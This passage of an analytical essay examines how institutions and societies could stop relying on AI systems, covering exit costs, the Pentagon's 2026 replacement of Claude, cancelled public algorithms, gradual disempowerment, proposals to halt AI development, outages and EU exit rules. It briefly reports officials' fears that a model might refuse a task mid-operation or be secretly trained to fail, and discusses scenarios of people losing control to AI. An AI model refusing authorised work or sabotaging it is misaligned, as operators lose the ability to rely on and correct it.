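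Suppose Sankt Göran moved to AI-only reading but had radiologists read a random fifth of its scans before seeing the AI's result. They would still read about 12,000 scans a year, and the department would still collect independent readings to compare with the software's. This would preserve both the skill and the records that, according to the third premise, people will lose. At the cancer rate in the Stockholm trial, those scans would include about 56 cancers. Eight radiologists sharing the work would each see only about seven a year, so the hospital would probably have to add old scans with known diagnoses to keep them in practice at recognising tumours.

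## What withdrawing from an AI system involves

A hospital whose radiologists still read a fifth of its scans unaided could stop using its AI software far more easily than one whose radiologists had read none unaided for ten years. This is the reasoning behind the paradox's fourth premise, that an institution that has lost its skills, staff and records will find it harder to stop using a system than to keep it. Whether the premise is true depends heavily on what the institution would do after it stopped.

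### Four ways to stop

An institution can switch to another supplier, suspend the system for a while, return to an older method or give up the task altogether.

| Act | At Sankt Göran | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Switching supplier | Another company's software reads the scans | The US Defense Department replaced Anthropic's Claude with other companies' models in 2026 |
| Suspending the system | Radiologists do all the readings until the vendor fixes a fault | Britain's Home Office suspended a tool that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality in 2020 |
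| Returning to an older method | Two radiologists read every scan, as they did until 2023 | Illinois's child welfare agency dropped a prediction program in 2017 and relied on its own staff again |
| Giving up the task | The hospital stops screening | Los Angeles police stopped ranking people by their supposed risk of violent crime in 2019 |

An institution needs a rival product to switch suppliers, but it doesn't need staff who can do the work without AI. A hospital whose radiologists had lost their skill could still change vendors, but it would depend on software as much as before. If the new product were as opaque as the old one, the hospital would find it just as hard to check.

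Suspending an AI system requires people who can take over its work immediately. Sankt Göran could probably manage for a week by asking its radiologists to work overtime, but permanently returning to two readers would add roughly 60,000 readings a year. Both are harder if staff have lost the skill. Giving up the task altogether requires no skill, so the harm depends on how useful the task was. The Los Angeles police lost a list of doubtful value, whereas if a hospital stopped screening, some cancers would go unnoticed until they were harder to treat.

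### What leaving costs

Exit cost has several parts, and opacity affects them differently.

| Part of exit cost | What it includes | Whether opacity raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Buying or building an alternative and connecting it to other software | Partly, because engineers can copy a written rule but must work out by trial what an opaque model did |
| Retraining | Teaching staff a new tool or an old skill | Partly, because staff cannot relearn the job from the system's rules |
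| Recertification | Showing that the alternative meets the required standard | Yes, because the evidence has to come from new tests |
| Lost performance | Slower work or more errors, during and after the change | Not directly, but it makes the loss harder to predict |
| Lost records | Past cases, settings and comparisons that the institution cannot take with it | Seldom, since contracts and storage matter more |

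Recertification shows the effect of opacity most clearly. A lender that moves a points formula to another company's software can type in the points and confirm on a few dozen applications that the totals match. If it replaces one opaque model with another, the two will disagree about some applicants. Two models that each make the wrong decision in 5 percent of cases can disagree in as many as 10 percent, so up to 1,000 of 10,000 applicants could get a different answer even though the models are equally accurate. The lender cannot tell which model is right about those applicants by reading the models, and for many of them it has no repayment record either.

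A system can also be hard to withdraw from because it is widely used, however it works internally. The whole American mortgage market, for example, used the FICO score. Deskilling makes retraining more expensive and lowers the quality of the work until staff are retrained, but it matters little to an institution that is only changing vendors.

An institution can reduce the loss of performance by running the old and new systems side by side until the new one is ready. This means it keeps using a system it has decided to leave, which is acceptable if the old system is merely expensive but much less acceptable if it is harming people.

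### Proving that a system is bad enough

A manager who wants to withdraw a system usually has to show that it is worse than the alternative by enough to justify the expense. If the two cost the same to run, the condition is

$$(e_s - e_f)\,N\,L\,T > X$$

where $e_s$ is the system's error rate, $e_f$ is the error rate of the fallback, $N$ is the number of cases a year, $L$ is the loss from each error, $T$ is the number of years the system would otherwise stay in use and $X$ is the one-off cost of leaving.

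Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to make 10,000 decisions a year, each error costs \$1,000, and the system has three years left to run. Withdrawing from it would cost \$500,000, and staff working from a checklist would get 6 percent of cases wrong. The office should withdraw only if the system errs in more than about 7.7 percent of cases. If reviewers find 64 errors in a random sample of 640 decisions, the true rate is probably between 7.7 and 12.3 percent, which is just enough evidence to justify withdrawing.

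If the office had kept its checklist and trained staff ready, so that leaving cost \$250,000, the threshold would fall to about 6.8 percent. A sample of about 345 decisions with the same share of errors would then be enough. A fallback therefore reduces both the cost of leaving and the evidence a manager needs to justify it.

Now suppose the reviewers can establish the right answer for only half of the 640 decisions, and find 32 errors among those. The share of wrong decisions in the sample could be from 5 percent, if all the unresolved decisions were right, to 55 percent, if they were all wrong. Reviewing more cases of the same kind would not narrow that range. A manager who wants to keep the system can cite the lower figure, and the system would stay in use under a rule that requires proof of harm before withdrawal.

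Transparent systems can have this gap too, but opacity removes an easy way to prove that a system is wrong. Under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's welfare agency spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and demanded repayment if the result did not match the benefits paid. Someone who earned A\$26,000 in six months and then lost the job would appear to have earned A\$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, including those spent unemployed. Anyone who saw the formula could find the mistake on paper. With an opaque model, a critic has to collect enough bad results to show that something is wrong.

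Even so, clear proof did not end Robodebt quickly. The full scheme began in 2016, and the government did not concede until November 2019 that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. In 2020 it announced refunds of A\$721 million. An agency that admits a system was wrong may have to reopen every past decision, which gives it a reason to keep defending the system even when ending it would cost little.

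An institution can also withdraw for a reason that doesn't require proving an AI system faulty. In 2019 the inspector general of the Los Angeles police found it difficult to tell whether PredPol, a program that predicted where crime would occur, had reduced crime. The department dropped it in April 2020, citing the pandemic's strain on its budget, which was far easier to show than a fault in the predictions.

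### The Defense Department's removal of Claude

The largest withdrawal from an advanced AI model so far also had little to do with the model's error rate. Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the data company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business agreed in November 2024 to bring Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies on networks certified for classified information. A contract worth \$200 million followed in July 2025. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had authorised in classified settings.

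After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering, took it as a sign that the company might one day cut off access or that the model might refuse a task during a fight. Michael told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the department might be dependent on one provider "without another alternative" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). The department noticed this apparent dependence only after Claude was in wide use.

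In the dispute that followed, the department wanted contracts that allowed every lawful use, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A senior official complained that the boundaries of both exceptions were unclear and that the department could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The official also said the department would need "an orderly replacement" if it cut ties.

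On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider. The plan from the start was therefore to switch suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours, according to Scientific American, and later added surveillance limits of its own after heavy criticism.

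The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the military kept using Claude in the war. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not want troops to lose important tools during major combat, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the later court opinion, reports that the department's chief information officer ordered staff on 6 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The deadline was therefore 2 September.

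Many users did not want to stop using Claude. A Reuters report carried by Air Force Times in March quotes officials and contractors, most of them anonymous, who thought Claude was better than its rivals. One contractor said that Grok, xAI's model, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff were delaying the switch because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Developers would also lose the agents they had created to search large amounts of data. Some people had gone back to searching datasets by hand in Excel.

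One contractor said that recertifying systems that ran on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, the head of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system takes 12 to 18 months. Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, so Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software.

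The withdrawal was also slower because some people expected the dispute to end. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly in the hope of a settlement, and contractors wondered whether to leave in a way that would let them return quickly. This was sensible for each of them, because money spent on replacing Claude would be wasted if the order were reversed.

By 10 September, Michael had told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him calling it a mistake that the Pentagon "was solely reliant on one model", whoever had made it, and pointing out that the supplier might have fallen behind its rivals. The department now wanted several models and had brought OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok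 into use. On 31 August it had also added both to its general AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Hegseth's deadline had passed more than a month earlier, and Genbeta notes that nobody had explained the delay.

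Accounts of when Maven stopped using Claude conflict. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Former officials and contractors told the BBC that Claude was still part of Maven after the deadline, and that the military had used it until late September for intelligence work and for operations against Iran. Both accounts could be partly right if the main model changed early while some workflows still used Claude, but no public evidence settles the question. Verifying the withdrawal would require an inventory of software across the department and its contractors.

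### What the removal measures

About seven months after Trump's order, the department announced that it had finished the withdrawal. That was much less time than Saunders had estimated for certifying a replacement. OpenAI's early deal helped, and the department may have sped up or postponed some approvals. The estimates also came from people who wanted to keep Claude or who sold services to the military, so they had reasons to expect a difficult withdrawal.

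The change's effect on the quality of the work is harder to judge. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster, but he was defending his own policy and gave no comparison of errors. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. Missing features probably explain most of that gap, because the government portal the official used could not run agents or connect to email.

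The removal therefore shows what it takes to switch from one AI supplier to another. The return to Excel for some tasks is the only evidence of what working without AI is like, and the official who described it thought the shift away from Claude was wasteful. Reliance on AI in general may even have grown in the same months. One official with access to the portal had told staff not to bring in any work they had not run through AI at least once.

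Opacity entered the dispute later, as a legal argument. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers said at a July hearing that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. Michael had earlier worried that a rogue developer might secretly train the model to fail. Those concerns are reasonable, but they apply equally to the models that replaced Claude. If the department had left because of opacity, it would have had to stop using large language models altogether.

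Courts have disagreed over whether the removal was lawful. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation, made under a different law. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. In November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court would probably grant one.

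The removal was possible because rival companies had models good enough to take over, political leaders were willing to overrule the users, and the department could keep using Claude while it moved. The department had kept no fallback of its own, so it relied on those companies for a replacement. A smaller institution with specialised software might not find a replacement, and few managers would order a change that most of their experts opposed.

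### Public systems that governments cancelled

Governments have also stopped using automated systems without buying a similar one. In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab identified 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, in areas such as welfare, child protection and policing. Usually several pressures combined. Agencies came to doubt that a system worked, journalists or campaigners exposed problems, and people went to court.

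Nari Johnson and colleagues studied how such pressure builds in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024). They examined 40 cases in which organisations gave up an algorithm because of actual or possible harm, and found six phases:

- discovery, when someone notices that an algorithm exists or may be doing harm
- diagnosis, when people work out what the harm is and what causes it
- dissemination, when they tell others
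- dialogue, when critics and the organisation argue about what to do
- decision, when the organisation chooses whether to stop
- death, when it stops.

A campaign may repeat these phases several times. Opacity causes the most trouble in the first two, because people cannot object to a system they have never heard of and struggle to diagnose problems in one whose records they cannot see. The patients who sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, for example, needed a court order to get the company's internal documents.

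Both studies looked at abandoned systems, so neither shows how often institutions keep a bad system or how those institutions differ from ones that withdraw. Both also depend largely on cases that became public, and a company that quietly ends a contract leaves little for researchers to find. Many of the cancelled systems were simpler than current AI models and had not been in use long enough for staff to forget how to work without them.

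Illinois's child welfare agency had unusually plain evidence that its program for scoring reports of abuse did not work. The *Chicago Tribune* found in 2017 that the program had given more than 4,100 children at least a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury within two years. If those scores had been right, about 3,700 of the children would have been killed or badly hurt. Meanwhile, children the program had not flagged were dying. The agency's director ended the program's use because it "didn't seem to be predicting much". The failure was visible without access to the formula, and the agency could withdraw easily because its own staff had never stopped assessing reports.

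Withdrawing from a system can be much easier when a replacement is already available, as England's A-level grading in 2020 shows. The pandemic had closed schools, so the examinations regulator, Ofqual, used a formula that adjusted teachers' proposed grades to fit each school's past results. When students received their grades on 13 August, about 39 percent were lower than their teachers had proposed. Four days later, the government abandoned the formula and used the teachers' grades, which Ofqual already had.

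The government could act that fast because schools had already submitted a grade for every student, and each student could see how it differed from the algorithm's grade. After the withdrawal, the share of A-level entries with an A or A\* rose from about 25 percent in 2019 to about 38 percent, and universities had to find places for many more students than they had planned for. The government accepted this because the alternative was to defend individual grades that many families thought unfair and had evidence to dispute.

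### SyRI and the burden of proof

The reason the Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) ended bears directly on the problem of proof. Public bodies could ask the social affairs ministry to combine their files on the residents of an area and look for signs of benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, property, debts and benefits. An organisation first replaced the names with codes and compared the combined files with a risk model. The ministry then analysed the flagged cases and reported those it thought deserved investigation.

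The government did not automatically tell residents that SyRI had examined their data, and it kept the risk model and its indicators secret, saying fraudsters would adapt to them. A coalition of civil rights groups, joined by a trade union federation and two well-known writers, sued the state, arguing that SyRI could involve mass profiling with advanced data analysis. The state replied that SyRI only compared existing files.

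In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that it could not tell which description was correct, because the state had not supplied information that anyone could check. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because it was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion into private life. It also saw a risk of discrimination, since the authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, and outsiders could not check whether the model treated people there fairly.

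The claimants never had to prove how often SyRI was wrong. Because the state was interfering with a right, it had to justify the system, and the system's secrecy weakened its case. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had taken nearly the opposite view in *Loomis*, where the defendant had to accept a score whose formula he could not see. This difference is a legal one and doesn't depend on what the software could do. If the Wisconsin court had required the state to show that the score could be checked, the same secrecy might have kept the score out of the sentencing report.

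The state also lost little by giving up SyRI. *De Volkskrant*, a Dutch newspaper, had reported in 2019 that the projects had not uncovered any new fraud, and investigators still had their ordinary methods. The government did not appeal. A court might be more reluctant to stop a system that paid millions of people's benefits each month, however hard it was to verify.

The ruling struck down one legal basis for linking files but left the state free to introduce another with better safeguards. In 2024 the Dutch Senate passed a broader law on data sharing between public bodies and private companies, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

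## Whether a whole society could withdraw

The institutions that have given up an AI system so far usually had help from outside. Rival companies supplied the Pentagon with replacements for Claude, and English schools had already sent the examinations regulator their teachers' grades. A society that gave up AI altogether would have no such outside help.

Suppose a radiologist can read 10,000 mammograms a year. Sankt Göran would need about six more radiologists to return to having two people read every scan, and it might hire them from other hospitals. If 50 hospitals of its size made the same change in the same month, they would need about 300 more radiologists, who take years to train.

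The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, because satellite navigation worked better, and started again in 2015 out of concern that an enemy might jam the signals. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never dropped the subject and helped the Navy plan its new course. If every academy had dropped it, the Navy would have had to start from old textbooks.

Plans for coping without one system can also fail when several stop together. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures may become correlated if essential institutions share models or infrastructure. For example, a hospital may plan to use its scheduling software to find extra staff if its scan reader fails. If both products run on the same model, an outage of that model would stop both.

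Competition makes leaving harder still. Suppose AI saves every insurer 5 percent of its costs, and each would give it up if the others did. An insurer that gives it up by itself must charge more than its rivals or earn less. AI developers have a similar problem. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), developers increasingly agree that progress may soon have to slow, but any one of them would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

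### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a society could lose the ability to change course without any AI system seizing power. The argument starts from the premise that economies and governments serve people because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. An economy that neglected people would therefore lose both its workers and its customers.

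If AI does most of the work, institutions need people less. A strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers with software. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies might resemble an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms and states in this direction, because firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to firms that don't, and governments will fear falling behind their rivals. People may also stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over. A medical student who thinks software will soon read all the scans may decide against radiology. Hospitals could then run short of radiologists and need the software even if it turned out worse than predicted. People could therefore lose skills just by expecting to rely on a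 machine, whereas the third premise of the paradox describes losses from actual reliance.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that having governments correct what markets do may only move the problem from markets to government. If AI takes over people's jobs, the state can support them, but they then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The companies that profit from AI can also use their wealth to influence the laws.

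Gradual disempowerment could happen without opacity, although opacity makes it harder to oversee. People could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Better verification would therefore not be enough to prevent it, because confirming that a system works does not restore a worker's bargaining power.

The argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in nearly all mental work. So far, labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 percent through more than a century of automation, and very few firms that use AI report cutting jobs because of it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, which would give earlier warning than a collapse in wages. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation permanently disempowers people only if they also lose every realistic way of regaining their influence,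 such as the right to overrule a system or the means to replace it.

The American government may already be losing some of its means of withdrawing from AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", while the administration was cutting their expert staff. The cuts are part of a wider effort to shrink the government, so they are not evidence that AI replaced anyone, but they remove people who could take over if a system failed.

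### Lock-in and resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. Technological upheaval has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it and people who lose their jobs or autonomy to oppose it. The outcome could also vary by country, because laws and institutions differ.

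Differences between countries would make withdrawal easier, because a country that kept its radiologists could help train another country's, as the Merchant Marine Academy helped the Navy. Resistance is less dependable. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

According to Jedlička's account of lock-in, people may stay with a technology that is not the best available because they have already spent money on it, built routines and rules around it, and need to remain compatible with everyone else. The width of railway track is a standard example. In Britain, an Act of Parliament settled the "gauge war" in 1846. The United States had more than twenty gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory hastened the spread of a single one.

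The last stage of the United States' move to compatible railway gauges is a rare case of a whole region quickly leaving a locked-in technology. In 1886 the railways of the American South moved one rail inwards on about 11,500 miles of track, mostly within two days. They had agreed on a date and prepared the track and trains in advance, so no company lost traffic by going first. They also had a proven standard to switch to. A society leaving AI could agree on a date too, but it would have no proven replacement unless it had kept people who could do the work.

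### Halting, freezing and switching off

Proposals to stop AI are often unclear about what would stop. A government could halt the development of more capable models, freeze the systems already in use, or switch those systems off.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Under the regime he considers, states would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing, restrict research that would make that limit ineffective, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models, on the assumption that none is catastrophically dangerous.

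The regime concentrates on training because it is easier to find. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. That advantage shrinks as training methods improve. If a training run needs $N_0$ chips today and the requirement falls by a factor of $r$ each year, it will fit on $N$ chips after

$$t = \frac{\ln(N_0/N)}{\ln r}$$

years. Barnett cites estimates of $r$ from 3 to 60. At those rates, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would fit on eight after somewhere between two and nine years. A ban on large training runs would therefore lose its effect unless governments also restricted the research.

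Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint and judges how reversible each would be. He rates five "almost impossible" to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, since nobody could confirm that every copy was gone. Societal dependence is one of six he rates "difficult". Once the economy, the armed forces and daily life rely on AI, voters and officials will see immediately what they lose through restraint, but they may never see the danger it averts. The ratings are judgements, and Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows where the points of no return are.

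For users who already depend on AI, the three ways of stopping have very different costs:

| Action | What stops | What a dependent hospital loses |
|---|---|---|
| Halting development | Training of more capable models | Future improvements |
| Freezing current systems | Updates to existing models as well | Repairs, security fixes and adjustments to new scanners or patients |
| Switching systems off | All use | Every reading that its staff cannot do themselves |

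A halt would hurt investors in new data centres more than it would hurt current users, which is why Barnett wants existing systems to keep running. But it would not reduce existing dependence. A hospital's radiologists could keep losing skill by relying on a model, even if the model never improved.

Freezing a model would make verification easier, because a hospital would not have to collect new evidence after each update. But the model would fit the hospital's patients less well as they and the equipment changed, and known faults would remain. A sensible freeze would allow repairs, so somebody would have to decide which changes count as repairs. Caputo proposes that government agencies go through a new legal process when an update in effect changes the rule a system applies, and that test could help with the decision.

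The harm from switching off an AI system depends mostly on the fallback. At the rates in the Swedish MASAI trial, AI-supported breast screening finds about 6,400 cancers per million women, while two radiologists working without AI find about 5,000. Going back to two radiologists would therefore mean finding about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening, though some of those might never have caused harm. But if a country no longer had enough radiologists for the nearly 900,000 extra readings and stopped screening, it would miss all 6,400.

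A US government order led to the shutdown of two advanced AI models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reports that access returned around 1 July, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

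Anthropic's other models kept running, so most customers presumably had something to switch to. The episode shows how quickly a government can remove a model that one company hosts, but not how people would cope without any models. It also shows that users may not choose when they leave. If an order from Washington cut off a system used by a hospital in Stockholm, the hospital would need an exit plan it could carry out that evening.

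### What pacing would leave unchanged

The best-known proposals of 2026 for slowing AI concern new capabilities, and none would withdraw the systems people already use. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter warning that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted mechanisms for later use, not an immediate slowdown.

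Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026). His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that would include outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. The essay rejects stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable", although Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

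Slower progress would give people more time to check each model before the next one arrived, which is relevant to the second premise. But banks and hospitals could become more dependent on AI during a slowdown, because existing models can do much more than most institutions use them for. The tools in the July letter would make it easier to halt future development, but they wouldn't help institutions stop using current systems.

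### The case for accepting dependence

Competition makes any single model fairly easy to replace. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make replacement easier still. Barnett puts the largest of these at about a terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. A hospital with its own copy and the chips to run it could keep using the model if the supplier went bankrupt. It could also refuse updates until it had tested them.

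Copies of open-weight models protect an organisation against losing its supplier, but they would also make it almost impossible for a government to switch off a dangerous model. Open weights therefore weaken a society's ability to withdraw from AI. Having a choice of models also does not help people who need to do without any.

A broader objection is that societies already depend on technologies that few people understand, and nobody expects them to be able to give up electricity. They need a way to recover when it fails. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power almost completely. Operators restored the grid within about 16 hours, using lines from France and Morocco and power stations that can start without outside electricity.

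The comparison with electricity is a good argument for judging dependence by how well people can recover from a failure. But everyone notices a blackout at once, whereas a lender may take years to learn that its model has started rejecting good borrowers. The grid also has engineers who understand it well enough to restart each part in the right order. AI systems that fail visibly and have working substitutes are much more like electricity than those whose errors nobody can see.

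Withdrawal can also cause deaths wherever AI performs better than the available fallback. This is a strong reason not to switch off a useful medical system just because it is opaque, but a much weaker reason to let the fallback disappear, since a hospital can have clinicians read some scans without AI while using the software for everything else. Maintaining the fallback costs money every year. Switching to it would cost much more, but might never be necessary.

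### Outages and drills

Recent outages have tested some fallbacks by accident. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours. Customers of British banks had trouble reaching their accounts, though many had probably never heard of the Virginia site. Amazon traced the fault to its own automated software, which left a crucial internet address record empty and could not repair it. Engineers had to correct the record by hand, so recovery depended on skills that automation can erode.

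Preparation can limit the damage. Netflix, which also runs on Amazon's servers, practises moving its customers' traffic out of an entire region as if that region had failed. When Amazon's Virginia region had serious problems in September 2015, Netflix by its own account had only a brief disruption, which it credited to these drills. Moving film streams between identical data centres is much easier than handing loan decisions to people, but a bank could run a similar drill by switching off its credit model for a morning and counting how many applications its staff handled.

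Using several suppliers helps only if they do not fail together. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. A firm that kept one as a fallback for the other could have lost access to both, although neither model had failed.

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems on the morning of 3 September 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error and fixed it in about half an hour, though ChatGPT had further errors later. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours, and its owner, SpaceXAI, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to affected "compute partners". Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage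 underway*, considered it unusual for all three services to fail at once. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence or was caused by a hidden shared dependency.

That uncertainty matters a great deal to a firm choosing a second supplier. Suppose each of two suppliers is down for a share $p$ of the time, and a share $c$ of that downtime has a common cause that stops both. Both are then down for roughly

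$$cp + (1-c)^2p^2$$

of the time. If $p$ is 0.5 percent, each supplier is down for about 44 hours a year. With no common causes, a firm that uses both would be without AI for only 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of the downtime has a common cause, the figure rises to about four and a half hours. A second supplier still removes most of the downtime, but far less than the firm would expect if it treated the two as independent.

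### Rights to audit, move and leave

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and many other financial firms to have an exit plan for any outside computing service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and data to another provider or in-house. The firm must test the plan sufficiently, review it periodically, and be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking its regulatory duties or harming its clients.

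DORA also requires contracts for these services to give the firm and its regulators rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and to provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running. The audit rights could settle in advance some of the disputes over access that have hampered auditors elsewhere. But using them well takes expertise in auditing models, which a small insurer may not have.

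The EU's Data Act gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers. Since September 2025, a provider has normally had to complete a switch within 30 days, after no more than two months' notice. From January 2027, it may not charge for switching. The right covers the customer's data but not the provider's trade secrets, so a lender could take its loan records but probably not the vendor's model. It would still have to verify a replacement from scratch.

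Such rules make leaving easier, in line with Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that can be corrected. But DORA's exit plans are mainly designed for one firm leaving one supplier. Suppose ten banks use the same AI company, and all ten name the same rival as their alternative. Each bank tests its plan alone and succeeds. If the first company then fails and the rival can take on only three new banks, seven of the plans fail.

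DORA partly addresses this. It requires firms to consider whether a supplier would be hard to replace, and European supervisors directly oversee the providers they consider critical to the financial system. Their first list, from November 2025, included 19 companies, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But a supervisor would learn more from a joint drill in which every bank simulated losing the same AI supplier at the same time. British financial authorities already run broadly similar joint exercises, called SIMEX, to rehearse major disruptions across the sector.
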